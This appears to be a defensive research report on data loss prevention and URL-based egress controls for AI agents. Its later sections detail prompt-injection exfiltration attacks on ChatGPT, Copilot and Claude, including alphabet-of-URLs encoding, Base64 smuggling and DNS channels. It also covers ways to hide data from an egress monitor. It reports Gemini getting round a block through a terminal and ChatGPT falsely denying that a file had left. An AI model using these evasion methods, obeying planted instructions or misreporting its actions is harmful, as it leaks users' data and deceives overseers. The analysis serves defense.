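Most of the recent figures on DLP itself come from surveys paid for by companies that sell a replacement for it. Cyberhaven's *The DLP Disconnect* (2025) and MIND's *Alerts and false positives* report the share of alerts that are false. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports survey answers on whether DLP had stopped serious leaks. Mitchell's *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (2026) reports a survey about leaks through AI tools.

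| Survey | Respondents | Paid for by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, 2025 | 300 information security leaders | Cyberhaven | On average, 51% of DLP alerts were false |
| MIND | 100 senior security and IT leaders | MIND | 47% of DLP alerts were false |
| Cloud Security Alliance, October 2026 | 433 IT and security professionals | Jazz | Of those who had lost data, 16% said DLP blocked their worst incident before data left |
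| Mitchell, November 2026 | 400 security decision-makers at large UK and US companies | BlackFog | Of those with a data incident, 77% said an approved AI tool was involved |

The two false-alarm figures agree closely, but both are managers' impressions rather than counts from logs. If half of all alerts were real, DLP would be far more accurate than most of the security tools in the Oxford interviews. Managers may be counting benign triggers as correct alerts, which would explain some of the difference.

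Cyberhaven's survey also used loaded statements. For example, 61% of respondents agreed that they woke up every day to new problems caused by their "clunky DLP". In the same report, Cyberhaven advertises that its product produces up to 90% fewer false positives.

The 16% figure probably makes DLP look worse than it is. The respondents had all experienced data loss, so the sample may leave out companies whose DLP blocked every serious leak. The figure still suggests that companies often learn of a leak only after it has happened.

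### Getting data past the filter

Small changes to the data affect each method differently.

| Change | Card-number pattern | Document fingerprint | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one paragraph into a new message | Catches any card number in it | Usually catches it | May catch it, but has less text to judge |
| Re-encoding the text | Misses it unless the software decodes it first | Misses it unless the software decodes it first | Misses it unless the software decodes it first |
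| Paraphrasing | Catches the number if the digits stay the same | Mostly misses it | May catch it, because the subject is the same |
| Splitting it across messages | Misses a number that spans two messages | Misses very short pieces | Has too little text in each piece |

The best field evidence on evasion comes from the 2024 IRS audit, in which auditors tried to take invented taxpayer records out of the agency. DLP blocked their first attempts, which used unaltered data. They then altered the data, got it out, and read it on a personal device. The published audit redacts the exact methods, but it recommends stricter rules against intentional theft. The IRS had reason to worry about such theft because a contractor had stolen the tax returns of thousands of the country's wealthiest people and given them to a news organization.

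The auditors also uploaded the invented records to outside destinations that the IRS network permitted. This is the simplest kind of evasion, because data doesn't need to be disguised if nobody inspects the channel. In Cyberhaven's survey, only 29% of respondents trusted their DLP to stop people from entering sensitive data into AI tools, and 30% trusted it with compressed or encrypted files.

Employees increasingly use AI tools as such a channel, often without meaning any harm. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% increase in attempted uploads of sensitive data. BlackFog's 77% suggests that approving an AI tool doesn't end the problem, although companies also use approved tools more, so more incidents would be expected with them.

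### A monitor for data hidden in ordinary messages

DLP looks for text that it recognizes as sensitive. The egress monitor that Metere described in May 2026 instead checks whether a harmless-looking message has data hidden inside it. For example, a misled agent could write "Reset link sent." and put invisible characters between the words, each standing for part of a password. The message goes to a permitted destination and a DLP filter finds no password in it, but the attacker can decode the password from the invisible characters.

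The monitor's main defense is to rewrite messages in a standard form. It removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters, and puts the fields of structured data in a fixed order. Stricter stages collapse repeated spaces and punctuation. They also replace synonyms with one standard word, since an agent could send a 0 by writing "big" and a 1 by writing "large".

To measure how much hidden data survives, Metere hid random bits in messages, ran them through the monitor and had a decoder try to recover them. The measure is mutual information,

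I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where X is the hidden bit, Y is the decoder's guess, and p is how often each value or pair of values occurs. If X is random and the decoder is always right, the result is 1 bit for each bit sent. If the guesses are unrelated to the hidden bits, it is 0.

Metere tested nine ways of hiding data in text, with 20 trials each. With the default settings, the monitor let no hidden data through for five of them, including invisible characters and lookalike letters. Data hidden with the other four (extra spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms and Base64 text) got through in full, although the monitor flagged it every time. When every stage enforced its rules, no hidden data got through with any of the nine methods.

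These results show that the rewriting works against the tricks it was written for. Metere sells the monitor and also wrote the attacks, so an independent attacker might find others. The image defense erases only data hidden in the two lowest bits of each color value, and Metere acknowledges that an attacker who used the third bit could recover everything.

The paper presents the weaker default as a tradeoff for having no false positives on the first day. But Metere didn't test the monitor on legitimate traffic, so zero false positives is a design goal, not a measurement. It depends on the claim that the characters removed by default have no proper use in an agent's text, which isn't true in every language. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that the monitor removes in the paper's example.

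The stricter stages would cause more trouble. Collapsing spaces could break a Python program, which depends on indentation, and swapping synonyms could change what a contract means. Metere expects such problems and recommends that companies first log what these stages would have done, then enforce them for one destination at a time. The strongest defense against data hidden in message timing is to send messages at a fixed pace, which makes users wait longer for replies.

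### What DLP costs the people who use it

In Cyberhaven's survey, 63% of respondents said that overzealous DLP kept employees from doing their jobs, and 60% said that employees were always trying to bypass it. Security teams reported spending 34% of their time on DLP administration, such as adjusting rules. The respondents were people who run DLP, so the survey doesn't measure how long employees wait or how much work they lose.

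Companies often respond by exempting whatever causes the most complaints. In the same survey, 44% of respondents had turned off inspection of archive files such as ZIPs, and 42% had turned it off for large files. Some companies exempted whole departments, including marketing (39%), human resources (34%) and finance (32%). Even if these figures are somewhat high, the exemptions are worrying, because finance and human resources hold some of a company's most sensitive data and anyone can put a file in a ZIP to avoid inspection.

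Approving exceptions individually avoids such large gaps, but only if the approver reads the requests. The IRS requires a manager and an executive to approve certain access that DLP rules would otherwise restrict. Applicants must answer four questions and renew the approval every year. Everyone who had the access had an approval on file, but TIGTA found that one person had given the same generic answer to all four questions. Another, asked how they would protect the data, had answered "Data". Their managers had approved both requests.

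A less visible cost is paying for protection that goes unused. FCW's *IRS spent $1.2 million on unused data security software, auditors say* (2019) reports on licenses for DLP functions that the IRS wasn't using. More than eight years after the project began, two of its three components still weren't running, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The auditors blamed technical, management and administrative problems, and told the agency to prepare for negotiations with the employees' union. The IRS had all three components in place by the 2024 audit.

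Many security rules also stay in monitoring mode, where they record events but block nothing. A company can sensibly start this way to find false positives before they interrupt anyone's work, but it may never turn on blocking. Reliable figures for how many DLP rules stay in monitoring mode are hard to find, but something similar happened with a malware detection system at the retailer Target. Target had installed the $1.6 million system before thieves stole its customers' card data in 2013. The system detected the attack and could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. One security team passed the alarm to another, which ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security centers avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms.

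### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft lets companies set a DLP rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from processing emails with certain sensitivity labels. In early 2026, Copilot summarized some of these emails anyway. In *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, Willing quotes a Microsoft notice confirming that this happened even where a label and a DLP policy were both in place.

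Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that the error affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported it on January 21, and Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3. Microsoft had publicly confirmed the bug by the time Underhill (2026) covered it on February 20 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. It had not disclosed how many customers were affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*.

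Nothing in these accounts suggests that the bug caused any email to leave a company, though some headlines made it sound like a leak to outsiders. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft told the site that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that it had deployed a fix worldwide. The user had written the affected emails.

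The failure still matters for egress controls because the rule was supposed to keep confidential text out of the model's context. Once the text is there, an attack like EchoLeak or SearchLeak could try to send it out. The companies had labeled their emails and written the right rule, so checking the labels and the rule wouldn't have revealed the bug. They could have found it by putting a harmless labeled email in every folder and regularly asking Copilot to summarize each one. The same test is useful for any agent with a DLP rule, just as requesting a forbidden domain is a useful test of an allowlist.

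### How much of this applies to agents

In a survey summarized by the vendor Harmonic Security in *The State of DLP in 2025* (2025), 66% of security leaders wanted to extend DLP to new uses, including protecting data in AI workflows.

The number of alarms is likely to be a bigger problem with agents than with employees. If a company runs 50 agents that each send 20,000 requests a day, and a DLP rule wrongly flags one request in 1,000, the company gets 1,000 false alarms a day. That is nearly four times as many incidents as the IRS's blocking component recorded for the whole agency in 2023. Having a person review each alarm would probably end as it did at the FDIC.

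Fingerprints are also less useful with agents, which paraphrase all the time. An employee who leaks a report by mistake usually attaches the report, but an agent may summarize it and put the summary in a search query, even if no attacker has asked it to disguise anything. Labels are less useful too, because the summary is new text and has no label unless the software adds one.

DLP methods that flag unusual recipients would also have trouble with a research agent that visits hundreds of new sites, because it has no history with most of them. According to the 2022 survey of DLP research, one such method had a high false positive rate where there was little history to compare with.

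On the other hand, an agent's task can be much narrower than an employee's job. An agent that prepares the payroll needs to send salaries to only one provider. A rule that permits salary data to go only to that provider would avoid the false alarm that a general salary filter raises every month. It would also catch an attempt to send recognizable salary data to another permitted site. Such a rule is harder to write for a payroll clerk, who may also have to answer an auditor's question or help a colleague with a mortgage application.

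Agents' traffic is also easier to record. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to generative AI tools. A company that sends all of an agent's requests through one decrypting proxy can have this kind of log from the first day. Before it turns on blocking, it can run a proposed rule against a month of normal requests and count how many the rule would have stopped. That count would provide the false-positive figure missing from the tests of URLGuard, the eBay filters and Metere's monitor. The log would itself contain sensitive data, so the company would have to protect it and eventually delete it.

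Strict rules should be easier to keep for agents than for employees, because a blocked agent doesn't complain or ask its manager for an exemption. But it may look for another route, as Gemini did in Antigravity when it used a terminal command to print a protected file. An employee who did this might be trying to meet a deadline, whereas a misled agent might be following an attacker's instructions. If an agent tries to send the same blocked data by a second route, the software should stop the run and alert a person. These alerts should be much rarer than single blocked requests, so someone might have time to read them.

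Labels may be most useful if the software applies them to the whole session instead of to the text the agent writes. When the agent opens a file marked "Confidential", the software can cut off its access to outside sites, and paraphrasing the file won't restore it. This is a crude version of what FIDES does, and like FIDES it also blocks harmless requests. A company can avoid many of those blocks by having the agent finish its web research before it opens the confidential file.

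## ChatGPT's link check: approving exact addresses instead of sites

Under OpenAI's link check, ChatGPT loads a URL automatically only if a web crawler has already found the same full URL in public. A URL that a model has just built containing someone's password will almost never pass, so the check doesn't have to recognize private data, as data loss prevention does.

OpenAI took almost three years to arrive at this rule, and attackers bypassed several simpler ones during that time. The rule still lets a little data through, because an attacker can learn something from which public page an agent loads.

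### The first image check

In April 2023, Rehberger told OpenAI that planted instructions could make ChatGPT leak a conversation through an image's URL, the method Noma later used against Agentforce. Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft fixed it that May with a Content Security Policy, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, but OpenAI took until December.

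Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes that first fix. Before showing an image, ChatGPT's web app sent the URL to an OpenAI service called `url_safe`, which returned true or false. The iPhone app had no such check. OpenAI didn't publish the rule, and its results were puzzling. Rehberger tried 36 images, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, including the one for "a" but not the one for "d". Using images that passed, he sent the word "hi" to his own server, one letter per request. Willison (2023) thought the fix felt "half-baked".

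### Choosing from a list of URLs

By 2024, the rule was easier to work out. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* concluded that `url_safe` mostly just checked whether the URL appeared in the text the user had supplied. A model could no longer add data to an address, but an attacker who could plant text could also plant one address per character and tell the model to load the ones that spelled out the data. Imperva needed only a single long address ending in the digits and the alphabet, because every shortened version of it also appeared in the text. To send a 7, for example, the model loaded the address only as far as the "7".

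Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, did much the same with ChatGPT's browsing tool. The user pasted a long piece of code containing a hidden instruction to open one of several addresses, such as `/20to30`, depending on the user's age. A second version sent a postal code digit by digit. ChatGPT opened at most ten URLs per prompt and never the same one twice, so each digit needed its own address. The model kept picking the wrong addresses until Schwartzman added a short Python program to work them out. OpenAI rejected the report as not applicable.

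The check also trusted some sites completely. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) found that the check approved every `bing.com` address, including search-result links that forward visitors to other sites. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* used `windows.net`, where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read its logs. Rehberger had reported that gap in October 2024, and it was still open when he built the attack the next year.

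### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading websites and any email account the user connects. It seems to have had no comparable restriction on the pages it opened. In June 2025, the security company Radware used it to steal data from an inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reproduces the email the company planted, which is the message about a restructuring that OpenAI later published as an example.

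Plain instructions failed because the agent would search for the strange URL instead of opening it, or open it without the data. Radware got further by telling the agent to keep trying, and finally to encode the name and address in Base64, supposedly to keep them secure. Radware reports that this worked every time, while OpenAI gives a success rate of 50%, perhaps for a different version of the email or the agent. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a firewall at the victim's company couldn't have detected it.

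OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August by having ChatGPT open URLs only exactly as it received them, without adding parameters. ChatGPT was still vulnerable to the attack from 2024. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, reported to OpenAI on September 26, planted an email containing a ready-made URL for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening these URLs in turn. Because requests can arrive in the wrong order, Radware also made numbered versions of each character, such as `a0` to `a9` for the letter "a", to mark its position.

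OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) reports that, after the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had provided it in the chat.

### How the check decides

OpenAI published the general design in January 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A crawler scans public web pages, as a search engine's crawler does, and records the URLs it finds. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
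2. When an agent is about to load a page or an image, software compares the full URL with the recorded ones.
3. If the URL matches one of them, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and waits.

If the crawler has recorded `https://shop.example.com/help`, an agent can load that page but not `https://shop.example.com/help?customer=ana`, even if both show the same text. The check doesn't need to recognize "ana" as a name. Writing it backwards or in Base64 doesn't help the attacker, because the result is still a URL that the crawler hasn't recorded. This is an advantage over parameter inspection, which needs a new rule for each new encoding.

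OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and also applies it to navigation in Atlas, its browser, and to searches in Deep Research.

A match is not evidence that the page is trustworthy, because the crawler also records attackers' public pages. Malicious content can do harm even if no data leaks. In one of Radware's tests, a planted file altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

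### Why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites

One of OpenAI's two reasons for not simply permitting well-known websites is that many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, as Tenable had shown with Bing. Redirects matter less when the requested address exactly matches an approved one, because the server writes the new address and the request reveals only which public page the agent requested. Unless the user is logged in to that site, the server has no other private data to put in the redirect.

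The other reason is approval fatigue. People visit far more than a handful of famous sites, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings. This is a good argument against short lists, but an exact-address check causes warnings too, sometimes where a list wouldn't. For example, it warns about a Wikipedia search if the crawler hasn't found that search's URL, whereas a list containing `wikipedia.org` permits every search on the site.

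### How much the choice of page reveals

An attacker who owns 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, can still have an agent spell out a secret by requesting one page per character. Each request passes the check because the page is public. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the check, and that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already.

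If an agent loads one of N pages, the attacker's log shows which one, and that conveys at most log₂ N bits. With 36 pages this is about 5.2 bits per request. A random 16-digit number contains 16 × log₂ 10, or about 53 bits. Sending it takes 16 requests with ten pages, 11 with 36, and 5 with 4,096, which carry 12 bits each. (A payment card number is slightly easier, because its last digit follows from the other 15.)

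Doubling the number of pages adds only one bit per request, so sending the whole number in a single request would take 10 quadrillion public pages. But many websites have a few thousand pages. If the pages run from `/0000` to `/9999`, the attacker doesn't have to list them in the planted text, because the model can build each URL from four digits of the secret. The check should approve each URL because the crawler has recorded it. If the site instead had a page for each of 10,000 common surnames, one request would be enough to reveal the surname of any user whose name is among them, which would cover many users.

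The check protects documents far better than passwords because larger thefts take many more requests. ShadowLeak sent a name and address of about 40 characters in one request. Under the check, an attacker using one page per character would need 40. A one-megabyte file would take about 670,000 requests, even with 4,096 pages to choose from.

### Caching, request limits and repeat visits

Embrace The Red proposes two ways to reduce the leak. The software could stop an agent from loading the same URL twice in a session, or it could reuse a saved copy of each page for a few minutes. Either way, each page would appear only once in the attacker's log while the restriction lasts. Another option is to limit the number of requests. The table shows the fewest requests any encoding would need to send a 16-digit number under each restriction.

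| Restriction | 10 public pages | 36 public pages | 4,096 public pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 requests | 11 | 5 |
| Each page appears in the log only once | Impossible | 11 | 5 |
| The same, and requests arrive in no reliable order | Impossible | Impossible | 6 |
| At most ten requests | Impossible | Impossible | 5 |

A ban on repeat visits works well when there are ten pages. An agent can visit them in about 9.9 million different sequences, counting those that stop early, so the log can carry at most 23 bits, which is still enough for a six-digit login code.

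With 36 pages, the ban on repeat requests makes little difference. The agent can choose among 36 pages for its first request, 35 for its second, and so on, so 11 requests still convey 54 bits. If the order of requests is lost, the log shows only whether the agent loaded each page, so 36 pages convey at most 36 bits.

These figures assume a code that is probably too complicated for a model to manage unaided. ZombieAgent's simpler numbering uses ten pages for each of the 16 positions, or 160 in all, and the agent can load the 16 different pages it needs in any order.

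A limit of ten requests only just stops an attacker with 36 pages, who could send 51.7 bits, and an attacker with 40 pages could get past it. With a limit of three, the attacker would need more than 215,000 pages, but the limit would also severely restrict any agent that does research. Limits also have to cover more than one prompt, because ZombieAgent could save an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email before answering each new message, which would restart the attack each time.

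### Addresses that GitHub had already approved

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a June 2025 attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code, which had a similar weakness. GitHub's pages load outside images only through a relay called Camo, which fetches an image only if GitHub has cryptographically signed its address. A model can't sign an address, so it can't put stolen text into a new image address.

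But anyone can submit an address to GitHub in advance and have it signed. Legit Security's researcher obtained a signed image address for every letter and symbol and put the list in an invisible comment on a proposed code change. The comment included an instruction for Copilot to draw the text it found using these images. Each image was one transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual. Copilot spelled out the description of an unfixed security flaw in a private project. By August 14, GitHub had fixed the leak by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

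OpenAI's check is somewhat harder to beat this way because an attacker has to wait for the crawler to find the pages, whereas GitHub signed addresses on request. CamoLeak also got around caching by having Copilot add a random number to the end of each signed address, but an exact match should reject the altered address.

Anthropic's looser rule let Claude's page-loading tool follow links on pages it had already loaded. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a gap in this rule. On his site, Paul told Claude to identify its user by browsing profiles letter by letter, with new links at each step. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The public index would probably have prevented this leak.

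Paul's server could create each page when Claude asked for it, so Claude never needed to load the same URL twice and caching wouldn't have helped. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had loaded, which considerably limits an agent doing research. OpenAI's rule still lets an agent follow a link if the address is public.

### Private data in public URLs

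OpenAI reasons that a URL that is already public is much less likely to contain a user's private data. That is about right, but some public URLs do contain private data. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) searched 6,094,475 URLs from security scanners, a web archive and sites where people paste text. They found 12,331 probable leaks, including 26 working password-reset links and 12 contracts or similar documents awaiting signature that strangers could open.

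That is one URL in 500, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole web, because the team deliberately searched sites that handle payments, logins and documents. Of 232 URLs that the detector flagged and the researchers checked by hand, 28 were false positives. The detector surely missed some leaks too, since a small check found leaks in 7 of 100 URLs that an early filter would have thrown out.

Almost two thirds of the leaks came from URLScan.io, a service that checks suspicious links and publishes the results. Email filters often send links to such services automatically, so a private link can become public even if its owner is careful. Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* shows links to people's OneDrive files in one feed of published results. Such links can enter OpenAI's index only if its crawler reads the pages that list them.

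This weakens OpenAI's premise more than the protection itself. If a password-reset link is in the index, its secret was already exposed before ChatGPT loaded it, and the request reveals nothing from the user's conversation. The larger risk is that a misled agent opens a working link and uses it up, or reads a stranger's document. An operator could reduce that risk by leaving URLs with long random codes out of the index, but this would trigger more warnings.

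### Pages no crawler has seen

Many useful pages can't be in any public index. A search for flights on a particular date creates a URL that may never have existed before. A shared document may have a secret link, and a company's internal pages are closed to crawlers. An article published ten minutes ago may be too new.

OpenAI's first fallback is to tell the agent to try another site. An agent doing research often loses little by switching, but this doesn't work for a form, which is meant to send the user's data to a particular site. An index can't show whether the user wanted to send it, so the user has to confirm.

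As Embrace The Red understands the check, a URL that the user enters in a message counts as safe for the rest of the chat, so a user can paste a link to a private report and have ChatGPT read it. But people also paste text that they haven't read closely, such as the code in Schwartzman's attack or the "productivity prompts" that circulate online. If every URL in pasted text counts as the user's own, an attacker can supply an alphabet of addresses without waiting for a crawler. Schwartzman suggested refusing to open links whenever a prompt contains pasted text, but that would block the private report too. Asking the user before opening links in a long paste would be a reasonable compromise.

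### The warning, and how often people see it

When ChatGPT asks the user, it shows a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog says the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It also shows the full URL, with buttons to copy or open it.

Showing the user the URL helps if the data in it is readable, as in `?name=ana+smith`. It would have helped much less against ShadowLeak, because a name in Base64 looks like the tracking codes in ordinary links, and a user who clicked through would have sent the data. The alphabet attack triggers no warning if its pages are in the index.

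OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often the warning appears, or how often people open the link anyway. When OpenAI calls the cases "rare", it is referring to attacks that have already persuaded the agent, not to false positives. Even if only 2% of the pages an agent wants are missing from the index, an agent that opens 40 pages per task will encounter at least one unverified page in more than half of its tasks. How many of those lead to a warning depends on how often the agent can use another site instead, which OpenAI could count from its own logs.

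Rahman and Kim also tried their attacks on ChatGPT, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. The model alone, called through OpenAI's API, had leaked up to 100% of the time. They couldn't tell whether the link check, the model's training or something else made the difference. A product that leaked in 6% of trials would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no leaks in 48 trials.

### Requests that never reached the check

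A link check protects only the parts of a product that use it, and Embrace The Red warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know it exists. The first version was missing from the iPhone and Mac apps. PromptArmor describes another gap, on the site where developers review conversations from their own apps. Even if an app blocked a malicious answer and flagged it for review, the image in the answer would load when a developer opened the log.

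Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found a leak in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. Like AWS's sandbox, it blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups. In a demonstration, a fake medical assistant sent out a patient's name and its assessment of the patient's test results. When the user asked, ChatGPT said the file hadn't gone anywhere. OpenAI finished fixing the leak on February 20, 2026, about three weeks after it published its account of the link check.

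### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) also announces a much stricter setting. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This prevents the alphabet attack, because an agent can still choose among the 36 pages but its choice never reaches the attacker's log.

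Lockdown Mode turns off or limits Deep Research, agent mode, images in answers, file downloads and live connections to other services. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be missing or out of date. OpenAI first offered the mode to organizations in February 2026, for people such as executives and security staff, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

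Willison (2026) likes the design because fixed rules enforce it, rather than a model that an attacker could manipulate. He infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. The arithmetic supports that inference, at least for secrets as short as a password.

Even in Lockdown Mode, instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can distort ChatGPT's answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will keep data from leaving, partly because apps that remain enabled can still send it. Administrators of company accounts can choose which apps stay available and which actions each app may take.
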